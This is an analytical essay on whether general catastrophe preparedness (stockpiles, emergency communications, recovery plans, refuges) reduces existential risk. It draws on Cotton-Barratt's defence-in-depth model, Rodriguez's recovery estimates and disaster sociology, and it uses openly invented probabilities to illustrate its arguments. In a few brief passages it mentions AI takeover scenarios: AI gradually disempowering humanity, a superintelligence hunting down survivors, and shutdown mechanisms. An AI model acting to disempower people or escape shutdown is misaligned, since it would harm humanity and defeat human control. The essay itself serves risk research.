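# General catastrophe preparedness as an intermediate goal for reducing existential risk

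## What does preparing for catastrophes in general mean?

General catastrophe preparedness means building institutions, supplies and skills in advance that would be useful in many different disasters. Examples include a clear chain of command in government, radios that work when the phone network is down, stored food, and plans for restarting whatever has stopped. Emergency managers do this routinely for floods, storms and earthquakes. Some people who study threats to humanity's survival want governments to do it on a far larger scale, for disasters that could affect the whole world. Most work on such threats addresses them one at a time, focusing on asteroids, engineered viruses, nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Sepasspour instead develops policy that would address several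 of them together.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second category includes outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, adopts it, as does *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey of how the world governs such risks. The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) follow that usage in the RAND assessment they wrote after Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. Under the legal definition, a permanent dictatorship would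 not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition is better for judging preparedness because it includes the permanent collapse that recovery plans are meant to prevent.

A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide but leaves recovery possible. The influenza pandemic of 1918, for example, killed several per cent of the world's population, and the world recovered. A global catastrophe could still become an existential one if civilisation never recovered. According to an essay from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, extinction is much less likely than other global catastrophes for every danger its author knows of, "with the possible exception of advanced artificial intelligence". He thinks civilisation would more likely than not recover from a global catastrophe, but he puts some highly uncertain probability on its never fully doing so, because nobody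 understands well what drives civilisation's progress. Much of the interest in general preparedness comes from the possibility that civilisation would not fully recover.

### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts protective work by the stage at which it acts. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes a catastrophe that has started less likely to become global. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone, and the paper also uses the term to cover recovery afterwards.

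Fire safety in an office building works the same way. Sound wiring and a ban on storing solvents in the basement are prevention. Smoke alarms, sprinklers and fire doors are response, because they keep a fire that has started in one room from destroying the building. Escape stairs, insurance and copies of the company's records in another town are resilience, because they let the staff survive the loss of the building and start again. Sprinklers count as response even though workmen install them years before any fire, because a measure's category depends on the stage at which it takes effect.

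Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are not sharp and that one activity may help at several of them. They also describe risk factors, which are conditions that raise existential risk without directly causing extinction. Their example is bad global governance, and a war between great powers would be another. In the office building, a risk factor would be a quarrel between the landlord and tenants that doesn't start a fire but leaves a broken alarm unrepaired.

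### Intermediate goals

"Reduce existential risk" is too vague an aim to plan or fund work around, and a single project is too small to serve as a strategy, so funders have looked for goals in between. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the standard definition. AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. An intermediate goal is a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is "more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal" but less so than "a particular intervention". Rethink Priorities gives two examples from global health, which are developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines and improving literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa.

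In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it had reason to think knew about long-term AI governance, and received 107 responses. Respondents gave their views on funding each of 53 candidate goals, their overall plan for managing AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from it, and when they expected AI that would transform society. The survey took place just before ChatGPT was released, and a team member later acknowledged on behalf of Rethink Priorities that readers might by then notice some odd omissions. The definition of an intermediate goal is less dated than the list of goals. If we replace "extreme AI risk" with "existential risk" in that definition, general preparedness fits, because it is more specific than reducing existential risk but less specific than storing a month's supply of diesel at every waterworks.

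Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey because it had trouble telling which goals were worth funding. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might raise it by favouring developers in states with lower safety standards. The foundation uses the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad, which adds to the usual doubt about whether anyone can achieve it.

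A calculation in the same post shows how much that doubt can lower a grant's expected value. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The chance of success is unchanged, but the expected benefit halves to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

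Luke Muehlhauser, who led these grants, spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with other veterans of the field. He reported very little consensus on which goals were even better on balance than doing nothing. The veterans disagreed on whether slower AI progress would make existential catastrophe less likely. Muehlhauser felt that agreement had been harder to reach in this field than in pandemic preparedness, where the same foundation also made grants.

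By April 2023, Muehlhauser was more willing to commit himself. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), he favoured measures such as licences for developers of the most advanced models, mandatory reports of AI incidents, and off switches for large computing clusters, but warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that they could do more harm than good. A couple of the 12 ideas look like emergency preparedness, but all of them concern AI or the security of its developers, and the list does not include strengthening the general capacity to handle emergencies.

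### What general preparedness consists of

The table lists eight components. It pairs each example with a counterpart that helps against one kind of catastrophe or a few related kinds.

| Component | General example | Hazard-specific counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and monitoring | A national duty desk, staffed day and night, that takes reports of any unexplained disruption and can alert every phone in the country | Telescopes that search for asteroids on a path towards Earth |
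| Legal authority and a named lead | A statute that lets the government declare an emergency whatever the cause, and names the official who then takes charge | A quarantine law that lets health officers isolate infected people |
| Exercises | A drill in which ministers lose their phones and half their staff, and do not learn why | An evacuation drill for a reactor accident |
| Communications that survive failure | Long-range radio, with its own power supply, between ministries, hospitals and utilities | A hotline between two nuclear powers |
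| Stocks | Fuel, tents, blankets and common medicines | A vaccine for one family of viruses |
| Backup food, water and power | Grain reserves, and generators at waterworks | Methods of producing food through years of weak sunlight |
| Trained reserves | Volunteers who can drive lorries, give first aid and run a shelter | A team that disarms radiological devices |
| Recovery plans | Duplicate land and payroll records, and an agreed order for restarting utilities | A plan for clearing radioactive soil |

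Congress has already written part of this approach into law. The statute defines a catastrophic incident, whether natural or man-made, by its effects: mass casualties, the exhaustion of state and local resources, and the interruption of government. The same part of the statute lists a population's basic needs, which PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 6, Domestic Security*, gives as food, water, shelter, basic communications, basic sanitation and health services, and public safety. People need these things whatever the cause of the catastrophe. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, the bill behind the 2022 Act gave a committee of federal agencies two tasks: to judge, for each risk, whether the government's plans for keeping itself running were adequate, and to produce a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs in a catastrophic incident. The first task is specific to each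 hazard, while the second is mostly general. Emergency managers commonly combine the two in all-hazards planning, which builds a plan around tasks common to most disasters and adds annexes for particular ones.

Some preparations are more general than others. Methods of producing food without much sunlight would help after a large volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, which makes them more general than a vaccine and less general than a grain reserve. Antibiotics treat only bacterial infections, but they are useful in nearly every kind of disaster because injured people get infected wounds.

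Owning things is also not the same as being prepared. Emergency planners use the word "capability" for a task that a government can actually carry out in a crisis. A warehouse full of generators is a capability only if someone has the keys, the lorries and the training to connect them. (The phrase "AI capabilities" has a separate meaning: what AI systems can do.)

Most of the table concerns response and resilience. Warning can sometimes help prevent a catastrophe, as can an authority that acts on the warning, but stocks, radios and recovery plans don't prevent asteroid impacts or wars. Preventing a catastrophe usually requires knowing how it would start, but there are exceptions. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that restricting access to dangerous information could prevent many risks from malicious groups, whatever systems those groups meant to attack.

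### Broad and narrow interventions

General preparedness can also be placed on a spectrum that Beckstead's thesis describes, from broad to targeted attempts to shape the far future. Broad attempts, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Targeted attempts, which others call narrow, aim at a specific effect, such as keeping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Beckstead puts teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which Open Philanthropy holds up as a model of what governance can achieve, was highly targeted. It paid former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their nuclear arsenals, and by 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

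Beckstead's talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), drew the line a little differently, between work on specific pivotal challenges and work on humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of them. General preparedness is plainly broad by this second definition but closer to the middle by the first, because people don't take measures like storing grain for their unforeseeable ripple effects.

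*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an article on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, distinguishes between the number of causal paths from an action to its intended effect and the number of steps in each path. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk along many paths, all of them long. Handing out bed nets protects people from malaria along one short path, in which someone distributes the net, someone hangs it, and it keeps mosquitoes off. General preparedness has many paths, since the same fuel store helps after a storm, a cyberattack or a war. The path from stored fuel to a working hospital is short, but the path from a working hospital to a lower chance of existential catastrophe is much longer and depends on claims about how societies collapse and recover that are far harder to check.

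The usual argument for broad work is historical. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. That person might help by becoming a teacher or defending free inquiry, but not by drafting telephone designs. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that the comparison is misleading. He argues that most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so there are now specific risks to work on. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow work.

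General preparedness falls between these positions. It needs less foresight than targeted work, because food, water and communications will matter in almost any disaster that leaves survivors. But Ord's reply still counts against it. If most of the risk comes from a few technologies we can already identify, preparing for unidentified dangers is worth less than it was in 1500.

General preparedness, in the middle of the spectrum, is capacity that people build for emergencies without tying it to a single cause. A competent civil service and honest courts would be worth having even if no emergency ever came, so they belong to the broader goal of improving institutions, which works largely by easing risk factors. An asteroid deflector belongs to the narrower goal of stopping one danger, because it would not be worth having if a different emergency came. Some proposals have a similar name but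 fall outside general preparedness. For example, Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* recommends measures that raise the takeover threshold, the level of capability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. Its first suggestion, better mechanisms for shutting down dangerous AI systems, builds resilience to one specific hazard.

### Four tests

A goal can be sensible public policy and still be a poor way to reduce existential risk. To succeed as an intermediate goal, general preparedness has to meet four conditions.

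1. Does it lower existential risk? Saving lives in a global catastrophe is worth doing for its own sake, but it meets this test only if it also makes extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, less likely.
2. Can governments and others build it in time, and then keep it? Stocks expire, trained people leave, and a capacity that has decayed by the year of the catastrophe is no help.
3. Does it avoid doing harm? Sign uncertainty applies to preparedness as much as to AI regulation. Emergency powers, for one, are open to abuse, and the arithmetic above shows how quickly even a modest chance of serious harm eats into a goal's value.
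4. Does it beat the alternatives? The same money, staff and political attention could go to work on a particular danger, including AI itself, so general preparedness has to do more good at the margin than that work would.

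## How could general preparedness reduce existential risk?

A catastrophe that ends in human extinction has to start, grow until it does severe damage worldwide, and then leave no survivors who can carry on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put a probability on each step. For a given danger and period, say up to 2100, c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes a global one, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. The chance of extinction from that danger is the product of the three:

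p = c × g × e

Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e. General preparedness mainly lowers g and e, and how much it can lower g depends on how the catastrophe grows. An epidemic grows in many small steps, which gives people time to act. For such catastrophes, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting the damage early, keeping teams and plans ready to respond quickly, and making sure that the catastrophe can't disable the response. For example, a plan for a power cut shouldn't exist only on a computer. These are all general capacities. A nuclear war leaves far fewer chances to intervene, because a few people in a chain of command can cause enormous damage in one step. A large asteroid leaves none after impact, because the damage is global almost at once.

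### Which factor to reduce

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves p. Suppose that c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, so that p is 0.01. Cutting e by 0.05 halves it and lowers p to 0.005. Cutting c by 0.05 lowers p only to 0.0075, and c must fall by 0.1 to bring p down to 0.005. So money spent on one danger lowers p most if it goes to the factor it can halve the most times.

A factor close to 1 is usually a poor one to target, because lowering it to 0.5 means finding a way to stop half of the catastrophes that almost nothing stops now. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would rather spend on finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and on securing food, which lowers e.

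They also argue for "defence in depth", meaning significant spending on all three layers, but only when the budget is large, because spending on each layer has diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first billion dollars spent on prevention cuts c by 50%, the second cuts what remains by 30%, and the third by 10%. The first billion on response cuts g by 20%, and the first on resilience cuts e by 15%. With two billion dollars, the best plan is to spend everything on prevention, which leaves 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the original risk. Splitting the money between prevention and response leaves 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. A third billion should go to response, and a fourth to resilience. A national government may well have enough money to fund all three layers, but a charitable foundation often won't, so the argument is weaker as advice to foundations.

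### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are also invented. They show how the argument works and are not estimates of the real risks.

| Danger | c (catastrophe) | g (becomes global) | e (leads to extinction) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

A programme of food reserves, backup power and emergency radio that halved the pandemic's e, from 0.01 to 0.005, would lower the chance of extinction by 0.0003. Eliminating the risk of extinction by pandemic would lower it by only 0.0006. Reducing the AI product by just 5% would lower it by 0.002, nearly seven times as much as the preparedness programme. Proportional changes are suitable for choosing between layers for a single danger, but choosing between dangers requires comparing the absolute fall in p, because a small proportional cut to a large risk can lower p by more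 than a large proportional cut to a small risk.

On these numbers, the programme would double its value if it also lowered the AI risk by 0.75%. So the case for general preparedness depends heavily on whether it affects the AI risk at all, and also on how large that risk is. If c in the AI row were estimated at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the AI risk would be 0.0004, which is less than the pandemic risk.

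Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes. To include permanent collapse, e has to become the chance that a global catastrophe leads either to extinction or to a permanent failure to recover. If 1% of global pandemics caused extinction and another 2% caused permanent collapse, e would be 0.03 and the result in the pandemic row would triple to 0.0018. The formula also ignores interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but also slow research on a treatment.

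The multiplication fits AI less well than it fits pandemics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a route to permanent human disempowerment that need not include an acute disaster. People hand over important decisions to AI systems and gradually lose their ability to influence events, until they have no realistic way to regain it. Without a clear catastrophe, it is hard to say where c ends and g begins. The paper also notes that some steps may happen together, and that a permanent outcome may arrive during a catastrophe instead of after it. The multiplication can still give a rough account of AI disasters that begin with visible damage, but it doesn't show that there are always three separate chances to intervene.

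### How one catastrophe can make another more likely

General preparedness could also reduce AI risk indirectly, by keeping another catastrophe from leaving the world less able to manage AI. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, a global catastrophe is a risk factor because it can weaken defences against later ones. Two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. Toby Ord also uses the concept of risk factors in *The Precipice*.

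The Tenerife air disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, shows the pattern on a much smaller scale. A terrorist attack at another airport forced planes to divert to Tenerife, where they crowded the airport. Planes there normally taxied and took off on separate routes, but the congestion made that impossible, and two planes collided on the runway. The attack caused the collision only by removing this safeguard.

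We can add this effect to the worked example. The chance of a global pandemic is c × g = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Suppose such a pandemic would raise the risk from AI from 0.04 to 0.05. The extra risk is then 0.06 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 0.0006, which equals the pandemic's direct extinction risk only because of the numbers we chose. In general, the indirect risk exceeds the direct risk whenever the increase in AI risk is larger than the pandemic's e. If e were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the indirect risk would be ten times the direct one. People who think humanity would almost certainly survive a pandemic therefore have a reason to pay more attention to what the pandemic would do to politics and institutions.

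The indirect benefit is still small for any single danger. Halving the chance of a global pandemic would indirectly reduce existential risk by 0.0003, compared with 0.002 from a 5% cut in AI risk. General preparedness might do better because its benefit adds up over several kinds of catastrophe. If the chance of some global catastrophe during the dangerous period were 0.3, halving it would reduce existential risk by 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0015. But stocks and radios probably couldn't halve that chance, since they would do little to stop a nuclear war. Preventing a catastrophe after the dangerous period also wouldn't count toward this reduction.

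### Do lesser catastrophes change the long run?

*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead 2015) gives the fullest argument for caring about catastrophes that most people would survive. Beckstead defines a level 1 event as a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a level 2 event as one that ends in extinction. He argues for a "dual focus" on both, whereas some people who care most about the distant future think work on catastrophic risk should concentrate almost entirely on level 2. He reasons that level 1 events are so much more likely, except perhaps in the case of AI, that even a modest chance of never fully recovering from one makes their total risk roughly comparable to the risk from outright extinction.

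There is little historical evidence about that chance of failing to recover, because nobody has seen a modern civilisation lose a third of its people. According to the estimates Beckstead collects, the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War each killed no more than about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid scientific and social progress of the last few centuries and so couldn't have interrupted it.

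Beckstead describes several ways in which such a loss could do permanent damage:

- Scientific progress could stall for decades, leaving people exposed to weapons that already exist while they make little progress on defences.
- An authoritarian regime could gain power during the disorder, and later technology could make its rule permanent.
- The long decline in war between states could reverse, at a time when weapons are more destructive than before.
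- People could make an irreversible mistake with a new technology.

The last possibility is the most directly relevant to AI. Beckstead thinks a superintelligent system would be more likely to have the wrong values if less careful scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world. A pandemic could have this effect without destroying civilisation if it made governments more frightened of one another or removed the people who would have insisted on caution.

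The main objection is that most catastrophes would barely change the long-run future. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* refers to the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that losing all future generations would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of 99% of the people alive. Someone who accepts this and expects survivors to rebuild will put nearly all their effort into preventing extinction. Muehlhauser, in a passage that Beckstead quotes, reasons that people are adaptable and that enough would survive most disasters in bunkers with stored food, water and medicine. He thinks AI is different because a superintelligent system could seek out survivors.

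Level 1 events might improve humanity's prospects by serving as warnings, or by delaying dangerous technology and giving society time to mature. Beckstead replies that warnings tend to be too specific. For example, people often cite the 1918 influenza to argue for better biosecurity, but it did much less to alert people to nuclear weapons. He also argues that preparing for a technology decades before it arrives is very hard, so the quality of the people and institutions in charge at the time matters more than a delay. This second argument is less convincing now than it was in 2015, because researchers can study powerful AI systems directly and would know better how to use a few extra years. A pandemic that interrupted the supply of computer chips could plausibly raise the risk from AI in some ways and lower it in others, so the increase of a quarter in the worked example is a guess about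 direction as well as size.

### Would civilisation recover?

The dual focus depends on how likely a global catastrophe is to cause permanent damage, so it matters whether survivors could stay alive and then rebuild. Luisa Rodriguez, whose research the Forethought Foundation funded, examined how likely a collapse of the world's food, water, power and government systems would be to lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered three cases.

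| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

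Rodriguez reasons that shops, warehouses and grain stores would support survivors through a "grace period" while they learned to farm, fish and forage. Many already know how. There are between one and two billion subsistence farmers, and if even a tenth of them could keep farming, more than 50 million people would have the means to survive without any modern system. She also considers evidence on the other side, such as the Franklin expedition, whose members died slowly in the Arctic because they didn't know the local Inuit's hunting techniques.

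Rodriguez's most important argument is that survivors would live in many scattered groups, and humanity would continue if even one group did. If each of n groups has a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is q^n. If 800,000 survivors formed 80 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. If each group's chance of dying out were 90%, the highest figure Rodriguez finds believable for groups of that size, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, or between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people dead.

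The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were a 5% chance that a single shock, such as a disease that was still spreading, would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Some parts of her analysis are also based on little research. She reports how long she spent on each section, and two sections on the most extreme case took her about an hour or less each. She describes the work as a first step. It gives good reason to think that collapse alone would probably not kill everyone, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the exact probabilities. It also excludes a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation.

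Rodriguez discusses stagnation in a separate draft, written between October 2019 and April 2020, which draws on conversations with Haydn Belfield and with Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to rebuild civilisation. She estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering a technological civilisation, and thinks recovery would take between 100 years in the best case and 33,000 years in the worst. She assumes that natural threats would cause extinction with a probability of 1 in 870,000 each year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The chance of extinction would then be about 0.01% over 100 years and about 4% over 33,000 years. The latter leaves about a 96% chance of recovery, close to the bottom of her range.

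These odds measure the chance of surviving the wait, assuming it would end, and they exclude wars and other human-made threats in the meantime. Rodriguez warned when she published the draft that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. She now considers stagnation somewhat more likely than she did, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

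Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, uses the historical record to estimate how long each stage of recovery would take. Going from hunting and gathering to settled farming takes about 2,000 years, reaching a complex pre-industrial state another 2,500, and industrialising another 500. The total is around 5,000 years if conditions are good, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. At Rodriguez's rate, the risk of natural extinction over 5,000 years would be only about 0.6%. However, Jehn thinks people would probably return to pre-industrial life within a few thousand years if the collapse hadn't ruined the environment, but he calls any recovery beyond that quite uncertain.

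The disagreement is about whether an industrial revolution would happen again. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but industrialisation began only once, in Great Britain, and then spread. Rodriguez notes that some historians think the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising, which would suggest that another attempt would eventually succeed. Among the historians Beckstead interviewed, David Christian thought industrialisation in a very general sense was almost inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought it needed an unusual scientific culture, without which nobody would have developed computers or antibiotics.

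A second industrial revolution would also start from different conditions. Jehn points out that people have already burned much of the easiest coal to reach. But survivors could melt down the large amounts of refined metal in the ruins and copy machines that their ancestors had to invent. Only one industrial revolution has happened, so we can't reliably estimate how likely another would be, and the chance of permanent failure could be anywhere from well under 1% to much higher.

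General preparedness could make the most difference early in this process. Rodriguez argues that society is much more likely to lose the knowledge of how to run the old systems once everyone who ran them has died. Seeds, tools, technical manuals and working radios would help most in the decades before that. Keeping some power stations and waterworks running would be even better, because society wouldn't have to industrialize again. Rodriguez expects that at least some regions would keep their systems going after a pandemic that killed half the population. A reader who commented on her first essay expects fear to keep workers away from critical industries, and doubts that the military could replace them. Protective equipment and trained reserve staff are relatively cheap, and they address that problem whatever the disease.

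### What would refuges add?

A refuge is a shelter whose occupants could repopulate the world after a catastrophe that killed everyone outside. Refuges affect only e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report opposing views on building them. Jebari (2015) proposes underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and continuously staffed. Beckstead (2015) argues that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection.

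Keeping a refuge continuously staffed matters most against a disease with a long incubation period. If people entered only after the outbreak was detected, some of them might already be infected. A permanently occupied refuge avoids this problem, as does a submarine already at sea. However, a submarine crew will eventually run out of food and may include too few women to repopulate.

Rodriguez puts the minimum population for long-term survival at between 100 and 1,000 people, so a refuge of a few hundred might be large enough. But on her analysis, it would determine whether humanity survived only in a catastrophe that killed far more than 99.99% of people and still spared the refuge. Beckstead's argument narrows that range further. Refuges may be worthwhile because they are small compared with national stockpiles, but they protect against few outcomes. They are a poor defence against agency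 risk, where someone is deliberately hunting for survivors. In the worked example, they could reduce the pandemic's already small e but would probably leave the AI row almost unchanged.

### Dangers that nobody has foreseen

A programme for a particular virus or asteroid does nothing about dangers that nobody has identified. Supporters of general preparedness argue that only general capacity can cover these. Lists of known dangers are probably biased, too. David Manheim argues that simple scenarios get more attention than risks that arise from several interacting failures or that nobody can specify clearly. He also suggests that complexity can make a society so fragile that the fragility becomes a source of existential risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas argue for studying society's vulnerabilities and exposures, because this reveals more ways to reduce risk. A hospital without a generator is vulnerable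 to every cause of a power cut, including causes that nobody has thought of.

General capacity can help with a catastrophe of unknown cause, but only if the effects are familiar. Food reserves help whenever people can't get food, but they would be useless against a new danger that worked by slowly reducing fertility or by changing who holds power. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give asbestos and the early burning of fossil fuels as historical examples of harm from widespread activities that nobody recognised as dangerous. In both cases the harm built up slowly. Stocks and emergency powers would not have helped, because people needed someone to discover the harm and a government willing to listen.

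Besides general capacity, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend other protections against unforeseen risks, including regular searches for new risks, better safety rules at institutions that do hazardous work, and ways of making sure that warnings reach decision-makers. These measures could prevent a catastrophe, which stockpiles can't do. Some overlap with general preparedness. For example, a duty desk that takes reports of unexplained disruption is useful for discovering new threats as well as responding to them.

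The argument's value also depends on how much of the total risk is unforeseen. Suppose that unknown dangers carried an extinction risk of 0.005 and that general preparedness lowered it by 10%. With these invented numbers, preparedness would reduce extinction risk by 0.0005. That is a larger reduction than halving the pandemic's e would achieve, but only a quarter of what a 5% reduction in AI risk would achieve. If Ord is right that we can already identify most of the risk, 0.005 may be too high.

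## Do different catastrophes call for the same preparations?

A flood and a chemical explosion do different kinds of damage, but after either one, someone has to find out what has happened, warn the public, call in help and decide where to send it. All-hazards planning relies on this overlap, which researchers have documented for decades in ordinary disasters. The overlap is much less certain for catastrophes that affect the whole world.

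### Demands of the hazard and demands of the response

The theory comes from sociologists at the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University, who studied what people and organisations did in real disasters. *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972) drew on the centre's studies of more than 100 community disasters over seven years. It distinguishes the demands that a hazard places on a community from those that arise from the community's own response.

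The hazard creates demands such as warning, search and rescue, care of the injured and the dead, and the repair of essential services. The details vary a great deal, as a flood requires sandbags while a radiation leak requires medical examinations. The response itself creates demands for communication, constant reassessment of the situation, mobilising people and equipment, coordination, and authority.

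Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, argues that all disasters share certain response demands, because large amounts of help arrive whatever the cause. Canadian researchers counted 346 organisations at one large fire, and 68 fire departments went to another disaster. The necessary people and supplies nearly always arrive, even when nobody has planned for them, but using them well is difficult. An official who has learned to direct crowds of unfamiliar helpers after a flood can use the same skill after an explosion.

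The tasks that hazards themselves create also overlap. Quarantelli cites a list of six functions that recur in most disasters: warning, evacuation, sheltering, emergency medical care, search and rescue, and protecting property. The same kinds of message persuade people to evacuate whether they face a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. He argues that a hazard's physical type matters less for planning than how predictable it is, how fast it strikes, how much warning it gives and how widely it spreads. Most earthquakes and explosions come without warning, so the plans for them have a lot in common. Chemicals can burn, explode, suffocate or pollute, so a single plan for "chemical disasters" would have to cover several different problems. He concludes that one organisation should coordinate planning for all hazards and add special provisions for unusual tasks, such as decontaminating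 a radioactive area.

The centre's advice changed on only one response demand, authority. Dynes and colleagues thought coordination required some system of overall control. By 1994 Quarantelli considered centralised command a poor model, because survivors and local organisations mostly keep working sensibly and have to make many decisions at the same time. A law that names a lead official fits his view if that official allocates resources and passes on information, but fits it poorly if everyone else has to wait for orders.

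These ideas became official practice in the United States starting in the late 1970s. Many federal agencies shared responsibility for disasters at the time, and the National Governors' Association pressed for a single approach to all hazards. In 1979 President Carter merged several agencies into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). One of them was the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, which had commissioned the 1972 report. FEMA promoted planning around common functions through the 1980s. In its 1996 guide, it told state and local governments to write a basic plan, annexes for functions such as warning and evacuation, and appendices for particular hazards.

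### Does the theory hold for larger catastrophes?

The research behind this practice covers events far smaller than a global catastrophe. Dynes and colleagues advised local planners against preparing for 10,000 casualties, because an event that large was very unlikely in the United States and imagining it could discourage people from planning at all. The deadliest American disaster they listed, the Galveston hurricane of 1900, killed about 5,000 people. They dismissed nuclear catastrophe as hypothetical and improbable for most citizens, although they expected some of their findings to apply to other emergencies.

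Quarantelli later argued that catastrophes differ from disasters in kind as well as in size. He set out the differences in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay written for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985, which he counts as a major disaster, destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, so people who lost their homes could stay with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St. Croix, so most people there could not. A catastrophe also wrecks the police stations and clinics that a disaster plan relies on, kills or cuts off local officials, and strikes the neighbouring towns that would otherwise send help.

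Some of the theory still applies at this larger scale. Quarantelli finds that individuals behave much the same in both kinds of event. They seldom panic, and neighbours help one another. He still thinks plans should stay close to what people do every day. However, organisations cope less well with the larger events. They take longer to work out what is wrong, pass on worse information and find coordination much harder, so they have to improvise more.

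A worldwide catastrophe would be even harder, because no unaffected region could send help. When supplies arrive on their own, the main thing missing is coordination, which general planning can provide. But if there isn't enough food, coordination only helps people share what there is, and ending the shortage takes supplies and methods suited to the particular damage. General planning would therefore probably solve less of the problem in a global catastrophe than in a flood, even though people would need coordination more.

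The theory also offers little guidance on deliberate harm. Quarantelli (1993), in *Disasters and Catastrophes*, excludes wars, terrorist attacks and sabotage, partly because they tend to last longer and spread wider, but mainly because someone intends the harm. An enemy might target a backup radio station, which a hurricane would hit only by chance. People in a nuclear war, or under attack from an AI system, would still need to communicate and coordinate, but we can't learn from a century of floods and earthquakes how well their plans would work against an opponent.

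### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader argument for general capacity in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, based on a contrast between anticipation and resilience. The chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* defines anticipation as control by "a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear. A ban on a drug is anticipation, while a biomedical industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience. Wildavsky's use of "resilience" is broader than that in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers, because it also covers fighting a catastrophe while it is still growing.

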